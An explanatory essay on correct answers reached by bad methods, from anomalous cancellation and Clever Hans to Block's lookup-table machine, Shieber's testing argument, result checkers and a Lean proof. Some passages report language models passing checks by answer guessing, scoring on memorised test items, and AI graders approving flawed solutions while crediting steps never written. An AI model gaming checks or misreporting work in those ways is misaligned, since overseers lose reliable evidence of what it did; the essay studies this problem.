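# Right answers for bad reasons: whether an unintelligent solution can be recognised when an AI's reasoning is opaque

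## Right answers reached by bad methods

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can give a correct answer for a reason that has little to do with why the answer is correct. It may have memorised the answer during training, made a mistake that happened to give the right answer, or relied on a feature of the question that accompanies the right answer only by coincidence. Researchers call this problem shortcut learning, the Clever Hans effect or being "right for the wrong reasons", among other names. Here, a system's method is the process inside it that produced the answer, whether or not anyone can describe it. An unintelligent solution is a correct answer that the method reached only through memorisation, luck or an irrelevant cue.

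A pupil asked to reduce 16/64 to its lowest terms crosses out the 6 in the numerator and the 6 in the denominator and writes 1/4. The answer is correct, but the rule (cross out any digit that the numerator and denominator share) is false. For 12/24 it gives 1/4 instead of 1/2. Weisstein's *Anomalous Cancellation* lists exactly four fractions less than one, with two-digit numerators and denominators, for which the rule works: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98.

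A little algebra shows how rarely cancelling the shared digit gives the right answer. Suppose the fraction is (10*a* + *c*)/(10*c* + *b*), where *a*, *b* and *c* are digits. Cancelling *c* leaves *a*/*b*, which equals the original fraction only when 9*ab* = *c*(10*a* − *b*). For 16/64, both sides of this equation are 36. For 12/24, the left side is 36 and the right side is 12. Of the 360 fractions of this form that are less than one and contain no zeros, four satisfy the equation.

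The rule would score 100% on a test of only those four fractions, but about 1% on a test of all 360. A longer test would not necessarily expose the rule, because Weisstein counts 1,851 fractions with four digits above and four below for which it works, and a test could consist entirely of these. The rule's accidental successes also depend on how people write numbers. *Characterising Solutions of Anomalous Cancellation* (2023) relates them to the number of digits and the base, and in a prime base, such as seven, no two-digit case exists.

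People watching someone apply the rule can also miss the fault. In a foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger retells a story from the writer Haim Shapira, who once reached 16/64 while solving a probability problem in front of engineering students. He cancelled the sixes, and nobody commented for more than a minute and a half.

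### Clever Hans

The most famous case of the problem is a horse named Hans. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, had spent four years teaching him with wooden pins, a counting frame and carrots. Hans answered by tapping a hoof. He seemed to add, divide, read, tell the date and pick the wrong note out of a chord. He did this for strangers even when von Osten was away, which made fraud hard to believe. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst described what happened next in *Clever Hans* (1911).

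In September 1904 thirteen men, among them a circus manager, the director of the zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, met to look for tricks in von Osten's demonstrations of his horse, Clever Hans. Different men watched von Osten's head, eyes, left hand and right hand, while the circus manager watched him as a whole. They found no tricks. Their report of 12 September ruled out deliberate signals, and also "unintentional signs of the kind which are at present familiar". Many readers concluded that the commission had confirmed that the horse could think, but Stumpf protested that it had asked only whether anybody was cheating.

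Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, ran the experiments that followed in October and November. His main method was to give Hans each problem under two conditions, one in which the questioner knew the answer and one in which nobody present did. In the second condition, someone held up a number card that only the horse could see. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that no person knew the sum.

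| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when nobody knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number card | 98% of 42 tests | 8% of 49 tests |
| Finding a named word in a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Hans was evidently getting the answers from people, and Pfungst next tested which sense he was using. He fitted Hans with large blinders and had the questioner stand where the horse could hear him but not see him. Hans got two of 35 answers right when he could not see the questioner, and 89% of 56 when he could. An earlier attempt with smaller blinders had given unclear results because Hans kept trying to look round them, and in 39 of 108 tests Pfungst could not tell whether he had succeeded. Hans got 72% of those doubtful tests right. Von Osten counted them as tests in which Hans could not see the questioner, which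 made the horse seem to do quite well without sight. Pfungst thought lax precautions also explained the successes one commission member had reported in tests where the questioner supposedly did not know the answer.

The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. After asking a question, people bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst then gave these cues deliberately. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20 times. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but held still until 14, Hans tapped 14 times. Hans would also start tapping if Pfungst merely stooped to write a note.

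The same cue produced some of the behaviour that had looked most like thought. When the jerk came slightly late, Hans had already started an extra tap and drew his hoof back, so spectators thought he had noticed his own mistake.

Hans's method worked as long as a person who knew the answer stood within about three and a half metres in decent light. Every ordinary exhibition met those conditions, so more exhibitions would have revealed nothing new. The commission had examined the performance closely, but Pfungst changed the conditions so that the cue no longer indicated the correct answer, and Hans failed almost at once.

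### Four kinds of unintelligent solution

The simplest bad method is memorising the answer. Language models learn from text gathered across the web, which often includes the questions used to test them and the answers. To check for memorisation, a researcher can hide one of the options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. A wrong option is hard to deduce from the question, so a model that reproduces it has probably seen the test. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), leading commercial models restore missing options from MMLU, a well-known test of academic knowledge, far more often than chance allows. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no method of detecting such leaks reliable in all circumstances, so most high scores remain somewhat suspect, though this doesn't show that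 any particular score came from memorised answers.

Memorisation also comes in degrees. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares two hypothetical models, one that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type and one that has seen ten thousand. The first may have to work out a new problem of that type, while the second may complete it as a familiar pattern.

A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the available cases by relying on a cue that may not hold elsewhere. Hans followed a shortcut, and so did image classifiers that judged skin cancer partly by whether the photograph contained a ruler. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) includes the classifiers in its review.

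A lucky error doesn't rely on a cue. The pupil with 16/64 made a mistake that happened to give the right answer. Whether a method is a lucky error or a shortcut depends partly on the tester. If a teacher kept drawing questions from the four lucky fractions, crossing out digits would become a dependable way to pass.

A system can also produce an answer that passes the judge's check without solving the problem. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) describe one such habit, which they call answer guessing. A model proposes a plausible answer, often from memory, confirms that it fits some of the stated conditions and never rules out the alternatives. One model's working included the line "I will bet on a small solution I missed".

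Ren and colleagues checked 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry for guesses, searches and other substitutes for a proper derivation. Depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers marked correct relied on such substitutes. On easy textbook problems, they flagged only 2.2% of solutions.

Those figures overcount unintelligent solutions in one respect and undercount them in another. One of the examples that Ren and colleagues give is a problem that asks for six consecutive prime numbers whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby to see which were prime, and multiplied runs of six until a product matched. Ren and colleagues class this as a hack because the model skipped the number theory that the problem was meant to exercise. But a whole number breaks down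 into primes in only one way, so a matching product proves the answer correct, and the same search would work on other numbers of this kind. The method doesn't depend on memory, luck or irrelevant cues, so counting it as unintelligent makes the total too high. The total is also too low in that the panel of AI models that did the flagging missed 39% of the cases that human experts had identified.

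### Networks, weights and written reasoning

A teacher can ask the pupil which rule he used, but most current AI systems have no written rule to look up. They are neural networks, programs that turn one list of numbers into another through a very long series of simple arithmetic steps. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes on the total, usually after a simple adjustment such as replacing a negative total with zero. Thousands of units make up a layer, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. In a language model, the first numbers represent fragments of text, and the last ones give a probability for every fragment that could come next.

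Engineers train a network by starting with random weights, running it on an example, measuring the error in its output, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. The correction depends only on the output. If one network crossed out the 6s in 16/64 and another divided top and bottom by 16, both would write 1/4, and an engineer who scored only that answer would have no reason to correct one more than the other.

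The finished model may contain hundreds of billions of weights. Anyone who has the file can print them, but each is a number such as 0.0213, and no single weight stands for "cross out the shared digit". Whatever rule the network follows is spread across a great many weights, and the same weight may contribute to answers about both fractions and French verbs. From here on, "opaque" describes a system whose method people cannot follow even with full access to its numbers.

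Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The practice began in 2022, when users found that models did better on simple logic and mathematics if told to think step by step. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* traces the next stage to OpenAI's o1 in 2024, the first of a line of models trained to produce such text unprompted and then use it as input. The text resembles a pupil's written working, but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told the magazine that it need not match what happens inside the model. Outsiders mostly see an edited version, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw text.

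An opaque method can still be a good one. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is opaque and has been enormously useful to biologists. Mitchell describes it as relying on complicated statistical associations that nobody has identified and that seem to work. A hidden method might be better than anything people have thought of. Nor does transparency make a method right, since crossing out the sixes is completely transparent and wrong. But when a method is opaque, we lose the easy way of checking it, which is to read the rule and try it on 12/24.

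### Who decides

The judge of a solution may be a person, like the thirteen men in von Osten's courtyard, or an ordinary program that compares an answer with a key or checks a formal proof line by line. Increasingly, the judge is another AI model, because models produce far more work than people can read. A model can also judge its own solution, although Ren and colleagues barred models from voting on their own work.

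Models that can solve a problem can still miss bad reasoning in a solution to it. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took sound solutions to mathematics problems and spoiled the reasoning while keeping the right answer, for instance by deleting a necessary step or shuffling the order, then asked nine models to grade the results. Each of the nine could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, but as graders, recent leading models passed between 17% and 48% of the spoiled solutions as flawless.

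One spoiled solution was for a problem about 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. It used a nonexistent "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to conclude that there were 20 trucks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with an equation the student had never written. The 195 American adults whom Sun and colleagues tested on the easier problems caught 74.5% of the spoiled solutions, which was more than most of the models caught but not enough to be reliable.

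People disagree about what the judge should look at. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether behaviour alone can establish intelligence. Defenders of outcome checks, in which the judge looks only at the final answer, reply that an answer needs no further support once it has been proved or has passed a severe enough test. Researchers who study shortcuts object that ordinary tests tend to contain the same misleading cues as the training examples. Others favour process checks, in which the judge reads the written steps, but critics doubt that those steps describe the method the model used. Interpretability researchers would rather look for the method inside the network. A more modest proposal is to flag any method that looks unusual, without trying to understand it. Opponents argue that a good method may look very strange to the people judging it, so strangeness alone is poor evidence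 of a fault.

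## Whether behaviour alone can show intelligence

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart. The judge sees only the answers, as the spectators in von Osten's courtyard did. In a 1952 BBC broadcast, Turing imagined a jury that would judge many times, so that a single lucky session would not count. The jury would sometimes face a real person, so that it could not simply say "machine" every time.

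Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", objected to Turing's definition of thinking in the opening pages of *Automata Studies* (1956). They wrote that an engineer could, in principle, build a machine with a response chosen in advance for every possible input. With a suitable "dictionary", the machine would satisfy Turing's definition, but it "does not reflect our usual intuitive concept of thinking". They believed a definition must take account of "the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses". The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), treats their remark as the first sketch of an argument that the philosopher Ned Block later worked out in full.

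### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block first repairs Turing's test so that his objection will apply to the best version of it. The judge is one weak point, because people are easy to fool. ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines, responded to key words such as "father" with stock questions, yet its author's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. A judge might also reject an intelligent machine because its style seemed mechanical. Block therefore drops the judge and grants that somebody has defined what makes a reply "sensible".

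He also defines intelligence as a capacity rather than a performance, since a paralysed person or someone playing dumb is still intelligent. Under the revised definition, intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. This is harder to attack than most attempts to define mental states by behaviour. An actor can fake pain perfectly without feeling any, so pain cannot simply be pain behaviour, but it is hard to see how anything could fake intelligence perfectly without being intelligent.

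Block's machine does that. He starts with every string of sentences that a typist could produce in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the number of strings is also finite, though enormous. Block calls a string sensible if it reads as a conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. A large, clever and well-funded team could in principle list all the sensible strings. To keep the replies consistent, the team might ask what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.

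The team then loads the list into a simple machine. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues this way until the hour is up. In a smaller version, the team stores a tree with one reply to anything the judge might say at each point, and the machine follows the branches.

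This machine would respond sensibly to anything, so it satisfies the definition. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, somebody on the team thought of that pun and put it on the list. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. On this view, two systems could give the same answers to every possible question and only one of them be intelligent.

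A two-way radio also gives sensible replies if an intelligent person is at the other end, but that person has to hear the questions. The team in Block's example finished its work before the judge typed anything, so Block concludes that the machine, unlike a radio, really has the capacity to reply sensibly.

### Echoes and Martians

Critics could complain that Block has given "intelligent" a new meaning. We normally judge people's intelligence by what they can do, and he has added a condition about what happens inside them. Block answers with the case of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once using a trick he read about in a comic book. Jones waits for the first grandmaster's opening move, plays it as his own opening move against the second, and then copies the second grandmaster's reply back to the first board.

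Someone who saw only Jones's moves would think him a genius. They would change their mind about him once they learned how he chose them, without changing what they mean by "intelligent". Block infers that our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading performances. But he thinks the machine's basic fault is its elementary processing rather than copying. If a cosmic accident had produced the same list with no authors, the processing would be just as elementary and the machine just as unintelligent.

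Another objection is that Block may be chauvinistic, refusing to call a system intelligent merely because it doesn't work as we do. He replies by imagining Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds, psychologists discover, work very differently from ours. Block agrees that it would be crude chauvinism to call the Martians unintelligent. He holds only that at least one kind of process cannot be intelligent, which leaves room for many kinds that can.

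He says the machine lacks "richness" of processing, which may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits that he cannot say much more. He argues that we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive, even if we had no better one. That is a fair defence of a counterexample, but it gives a judge little help with an unfamiliar method that is neither clearly intelligent, like a Martian's, nor clearly unintelligent, like a toaster's.

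### Doubts about the verdict

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. He concludes that the example supports a version of behaviourism. He sides with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

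Ben-Yami's position requires that the machine would behave differently from an intelligent speaker in some way. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) points out that the machine depends on two conditions, each of which suggests a difference. The conversation must have a fixed time limit, because the table runs out. The judges must not compare notes, because a tree with one reply for each situation gives exactly the same answers to every judge who types the same remarks.

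Neither difference seems important enough to settle whether the machine is intelligent. Block observes that people have time limits too, since they die, and that few could get through a ninety-year test. The repeated answers disappear if the machine chooses at random among several stored replies, as it did in Block's first version. A larger table can always remove a particular oddity of behaviour, but most people would consider it no more intelligent than a smaller one.

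McDermott doubts that the table is unintelligent at all, and he begins with how it was made. If an actor pretending to be Aunt Bertha answered the judge over a wire, nobody would accept that as a machine passing the test. Now suppose a vast crowd of actors works one remark ahead. Each records a reply to one thing the judge might say next, and the judge receives whichever recording fits. The judge is still talking to actors, with a short delay. The crowd could work two remarks ahead, then three, and finally the whole hour ahead, at which point the recordings would amount to Block's table. McDermott finds no length of delay at which the judge stops talking to the actors, so he disqualifies any table that people made in this way.

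McDermott then describes how a table could arise without them. Suppose that an ordinary computer program can converse like Aunt Bertha and is intelligent. It repeatedly reads the judge's remark, reacts to it using a store of beliefs, and updates the store. Programmers routinely use compilers, which can rewrite a program to run faster without changing what it does. McDermott imagines a compiler with unlimited space and time. It removes the instruction to read a remark and react to it, and substitutes a huge list with a separate line for every possible remark.

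The judge's first remark is now fixed on each line, so the compiler can work out the reply and the new beliefs in advance and store them. It then does the same for the second remark, and the third, until every conversation reaches the one-hour limit. By then the program no longer needs its beliefs, and has become a list of conditions and replies equivalent to Block's table. Each step was mechanical, and none changed the program's behaviour. McDermott sees no plausible point in this series at which the intelligence disappeared, and concludes that nobody can dismiss the table out of hand.

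Other philosophers had compared the machine to a person who finds square roots by looking them up and doesn't understand what a square root is. McDermott calls this a fallacy because they single out the part of the computer that does the looking up and ask what a person with that job would understand. He thinks they should compare a person with the whole table.

McDermott's argument is weakest where the compiler works out the replies in advance. The compiler has to run the relevant parts of Aunt Bertha's program to find out how it would reply to a remark. If running the program amounts to thinking, the thinking happens during compilation, and the table records its results. That looks very much like the crowd of actors, whom McDermott ruled out. Block's defenders could accept every step and reply that intelligence went into making the table, just as mathematical skill goes into making a table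 of square roots.

McDermott's stronger point is the more modest one that people find it easy to call the table trivial partly because they picture something like an ordinary chatbot with a longer script. The table would be nothing like that. He assumes that a computer could in principle model a human mind, and he sets aside whether the model would have conscious experiences.

### Exponential size

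Block cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's test takes 100 sentences. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly common words, and estimates 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks at each turn. For about fifty exchanges he puts the size of the tree at 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰. (Fifty factors of 10³⁶⁷ would make 10¹⁸³⁵⁰, but nothing depends on the difference.)

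Block is attacking a definition, so his counterexample only has to be logically possible, even if nobody could build it. The size of the table still leads to the most serious objection he considers, the eighth on his list, which he credits to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Two pioneers of AI, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, had described the task of intelligence as averting the exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step of a problem multiplies the work. If one more step takes ten times the resources, three more take 1,000 times. The objector therefore proposes that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly in a way that averts this explosion, which would exclude Block's table.

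Block replies that anyone who adopts this amendment concedes his main point. The amendment concerns how a system produces its answers, so it is a form of psychologism.

He also finds the word "averts" ambiguous. If it means postponing the explosion for long enough to finish the task, the amendment might let some version of his machine pass. The team could restrict the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, and use the tree instead of the list. It could also aim to match an ordinary person, who gets bored and misreads things, and fill gaps with ELIZA's tricks. If "averts" means avoiding the explosion altogether, the amendment might exclude humans too. Our brains may use methods that would explode on longer problems, and succeed only because the problems they meet are short enough.

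Finally, Block calls the amendment ad hoc and predicts that other counterexamples will get round it. He describes a computer that stores the position, velocity and charge of every particle in your body. It calculates how they would move as light from the screen reached your eyes, and so what your fingers would type. Because the computer would solve the same equations repeatedly, it might need no more apparatus for a year's conversation than for an hour's. Block says that this machine is arguably unintelligent too, as are machines that simulate your neurons or your psychology.

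This part of his reply is much less convincing than the table. A detailed simulation of a brain is hardly elementary processing, and Block admits that he lacks the space to argue the case properly. Shieber reports that Block told him in 2002 that his remarks on such simulations went too far.

### Ruling out the table by testing

Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible and that a definition of intelligence has to exclude it, but he thinks a behavioural test can still show intelligence. He argues that a limit on size is not ad hoc, because the machine seems stupid for relying on memorisation, and banning exponential storage is a precise way to ban memorisation. On his amended view, a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to any remarks without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. A test would then have to establish that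 the ability is general and that the storage is limited.

For the first task he borrows the idea of an interactive proof, which computer scientists introduced in 1985. Suppose someone claims to know that two complicated networks of dots and lines have different structures. You secretly choose one, shuffle its dots, and ask which network it came from. A person who can compare the structures will always answer correctly if they differ, but can only guess if they are the same. A guesser will survive one round half the time, but twenty rounds less than once in a million attempts. This isn't a proof in the ordinary sense, but you can make the chance of error as small as you like by adding rounds.

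Shieber compares a conversation test to throwing darts at a board. If the darts land at random and three-quarters of them hit a red area, then red probably covers a large part of the board, including places that no dart touched. The board stands for all possible conversations, and the red area for those that the machine would handle sensibly. Let *L* be the smallest share of the board that counts as a general ability, *S* the pass mark and *k* the number of tests. A false positive is a machine that would handle less than *L* of all conversations but scores above *S* on the sample. Its probability is less than

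exp(−*ck*), where *c* = (*L* − *S*)² / (2(1 − *L*)).

The bound comes from counting failures. Suppose *L* is 1/2 and *S* is 3/4. A machine that can handle only half of all conversations should fail about half of its tests, but to pass it must fail no more than a quarter. The chance of such a low failure rate shrinks exponentially as the number of tests grows. With these values *c* is 1/16, so the bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and about 7 in 10²⁸ for 1,000.

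For 300 tests, Shieber puts the chance of a false positive at 1 in 10¹⁰, as does his shorter account, *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006). He adds that testing a population the size of humanity should produce no false positives. But his formula gives about 7 in 10⁹, which would allow up to 57 false positives among eight billion machines. The error doesn't undermine his argument, because the formula gives only an upper limit, and the exact chance of getting at least 225 heads in 300 tosses of a fair coin is below 1 in 10¹⁷.

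The second task is to show that the machine isn't using a giant table. If the thousand test conversations were known in advance, the machine could store only those. But if the judge chose them at random, a high score is strong evidence that the machine could also handle at least half of the conversations the judge never tried. The number of possible conversations doubles with each extra bit of length, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice. A table of all *n*-bit conversations needs about 2ⁿ entries, and a table of half of them still needs about 2ⁿ⁻¹. If the universe has no room for that many entries, the machine must be using some other method.

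Shieber estimates how much information the universe could store. He allows one bit for every cube whose sides are 10⁻³⁵ metres long, roughly the scale below which physicists think nothing could store information. A cubic metre then holds 10¹⁰⁵ bits. The region of the universe that could have affected us since the big bang is smaller than 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, so it holds at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. That is about 2⁶⁶⁴, and he rounds the exponent to 670. English carries about one bit per character, since most letters are easy to predict from the ones before. Conversations of about 670 characters, or 140 words, are therefore too varied for any table to cover.

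At normal speaking speed, 140 words take less than a minute. The estimate of the universe's capacity hardly matters, because 800 words would be enough even if it were 10¹²⁰⁰ bits. Block had suggested that if matter were infinitely divisible, his machine's tapes might fit inside a human head. Shieber answers with the holographic principle, a result in physics that limits the information in a region by its surface area, however finely matter divides. This limit lowers his estimate for the universe to about 10¹²⁰ bits.

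The same calculation applies to actual language models. A model with 500 billion weights of 16 bits each stores 8 × 10¹² bits. A complete table of that size could cover only about 43 bits of conversation, or roughly nine words. Models now converse sensibly for thousands of words, so they cannot be looking up their replies in one. That rules out Block's machine, but it doesn't establish that a model is intelligent. Shieber, too, claims only to have defeated Block's argument against the Turing test, and he leaves open whether another argument might succeed.

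### Small tables and small rules

Shieber's statistics depend on questions drawn at random from everything a judge could type. No actual judge chooses questions that way, because most of what a person could type is gibberish, as McDermott notes, and people ask about what interests them. A judge who follows up on weak answers may find a fault faster than random questions would, as Shieber points out. But a judge can also keep, knowingly or not, to questions the machine happens to answer well.

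Shieber says that researchers on language programs learned to distrust published transcripts because a demonstrator can steer the conversation towards topics the program handles well, and the transcript will look just like one from a real test. They call this a "cooked demo". Von Osten's exhibitions unintentionally had the same defect, because a person who knew the answer was always in view.

Several tests may also give no more evidence than one. Shieber gives a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at once and sends each judge's messages to the other. Both judges would be talking to someone fluent and intelligent, as Jones's grandmasters were, but the program would deserve none of the credit.

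Shieber's argument excludes memorisation only when the judge draws fresh questions from a range too large to store. No computer could store every possible conversation, whereas a published examination and its answers would fit on any laptop. A model trained on them could therefore get full marks without exponential storage.

A shortcut is harder to exclude because it needs too little storage for a storage limit to rule it out. The rule "cross out the shared digit" fits on one line and gives an answer for fractions of any length. If the judge drew every question from the four fractions for which the rule works, Shieber's bound would still be correct, but it would describe the rule's success only on those four.

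A shortcut could survive a fair random test if its cue failed only in rare cases. With a pass mark of three-quarters, a rule that works for 90% of the board will almost always pass a long test, and the remaining 10% may contain the cases that matter most. Neural networks often learn such compact rules. To catch one, a judge needs some idea of which cue to remove, as Pfungst had when he arranged for nobody present to know the answer.

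## The view that a checked answer is enough

Pfungst had to find Hans's cue because he wanted to know whether the horse could calculate. Someone who only wanted the sum of two numbers could have added them on paper and seen at once whether Hans was right. Many people who build and use AI care only about the answer. They say it doesn't matter how the system found an answer if they can verify it.

Sébastien Bubeck, who works on OpenAI's reasoning models, told Quanta Magazine that the company wants models that solve important problems and speed up research. He finds it more productive to discuss what the models can do than to explain their successes away. AlphaFold, Melanie Mitchell's example of an opaque system that works, fits this attitude because a laboratory can measure a protein's shape and compare it with the prediction.

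The pupil who crosses out the 6s in 26/65 gets 2/5. The two fractions are equal, since 26 × 5 and 65 × 2 are both 130. They would still be equal even if he had copied the answer or picked it at random. On this view, calling his solution unintelligent criticises the pupil but gives no reason to doubt his answer.

### Checks that cost less than the work

The view is most useful when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Computer scientists often illustrate this with matrices, which are tables of numbers that can turn one column of numbers into another. To get each new entry, you multiply a row of the matrix by the old column, entry by entry, and add up the results. The product *AB* is the single matrix that has the same effect as applying *B* and then *A*.

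Suppose a program outputs *C* as the product of two matrices, *A* and *B*, each with *n* rows and *n* columns. Redoing the work by the schoolbook method takes *n*³ multiplications, or a billion when *n* is 1,000. Rūsiņš Freivalds gave a faster check in *Probabilistic Machines Can Use Less Running Time* (1977). The judge tosses a coin to set each entry of a column *r* to 0 or 1, computes *Br*, and then compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. Each of the three multiplications takes about *n*² steps, or a million when *n* is 1,000. If *C* is right, the two columns always agree.

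For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program writes 51 instead of 50. If the coins give *r* = (0, 1), then *A*(*Br*) is (22, 50) and *Cr* is (22, 51), which exposes the mistake. The column (1, 1) exposes it too. The columns (0, 0) and (1, 0) multiply the wrong entry by zero, so the judge misses the mistake in one round with probability 1/2.

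A wrong product passes each round with probability at most 1/2. If *C* is wrong, the matrix *D* = *AB* − *C* has a nonzero entry *d*, say in row *i* and column *j*. The judge misses the error only if every entry of *Dr* is zero. Once the judge has tossed every coin except the *j*th, entry *i* of *Dr* will be some fixed number if the last coin gives 0, and that number plus *d* if it gives 1. These cannot both be zero, so at least one result of the last toss exposes the error. With fresh coins each time, a wrong product passes 20 rounds with probability at most 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. For matrices of 1,000 rows, the 20 rounds take about 60 million steps instead of a billion.

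Shieber's bound on conversation tests held only if the judge drew questions at random from all possible questions. Freivalds' bound makes no assumption about the questions, because the randomness comes entirely from the judge's coin tosses. It therefore covers any wrong product, including one that a program reached by a shortcut. But the judge has to toss the coins after the program has output *C*. If the program had access to *r* = (1, 0) beforehand, it could pass the check with only the first column of *C* correct.

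In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan (1989) turned such tricks into a general theory of result checking. Their checker is a small program that checks one answer from a larger program, and may run the larger program on other inputs to do so. It must accept if the larger program is right on every input and reject if the answer being checked is wrong, in each case with a chance of error that the user can make as small as desired. The checker must also do much less work of its own than solving the problem would take, so that it can't be a second copy of the program with the same mistakes.

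One of their checkers uses the game with shuffled networks that Shieber later borrowed. When a program outputs that two networks have different structures, the checker plays the game with it, and each round has at least a 1/2 chance of exposing the answer if it is false.

Blum and Kannan's conditions allow the checker to either accept or reject a program that is right on this input but wrong on others. Acceptance is therefore evidence that this answer is right, but it doesn't certify the program, so the user has to run the checker again on the next answer.

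A program can also make checking easier by supplying evidence. *Certifying Algorithms* (Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) describes programs that return a certificate with each answer, which is extra information that a simple checker can use to confirm the answer. To put 26/65 in lowest terms, a program needs the largest number that divides both 26 and 65. It might return 13, along with the equation 13 = 65 − 2 × 26. Division shows that 13 is a common divisor. The equation shows that no larger one exists, because any number that divides both 26 and 65 must also divide 13. A reader can check both facts without knowing anything about the program.

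### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Zeta takes complex numbers, which have two coordinates. According to the hypothesis, all of zeta's zeros, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, lie on the line where the first coordinate (the real part) is 1/2. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to any size stays as close as possible to its expected value. The bare answer "true" from an AI system would be worthless, since a coin toss would produce it half the time, so mathematicians need a certificate, which in their field is a proof.

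On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. It was written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Fukui (2026) reports in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that it has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Alpöge released a four-page note with it but no paper, because he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument. Three days later, Maier (2026) wrote in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end.

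Lean relies on a small program called the kernel, which, as Maier explains, checks that each step of a proof obeys the rules of logic. A proof that passes shows that the theorem follows from the axioms (the basic assumptions of mathematics). The kernel checks the proof that Alpöge and Claude set out to produce, not what happened inside Claude, so the proof would still have passed if the model had stumbled on all 17 million lines by luck.

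People still have to check that the kernel has accepted the right thing. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard sets out four questions for doing this in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. One is whether the statement in the code means what mathematicians think it means. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which no natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would still accept it as a well-formed statement.

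This question was easier for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that specialists had vetted, so Alpöge and Claude did not have to write one. Other famous theorems lack this advantage. Buzzard describes a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully.

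Buzzard also asks whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without an error. Dozens of people reported that Alpöge's code did, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Sutherland also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib the proof used matched the official one byte for byte, so nobody had tampered with its definitions.

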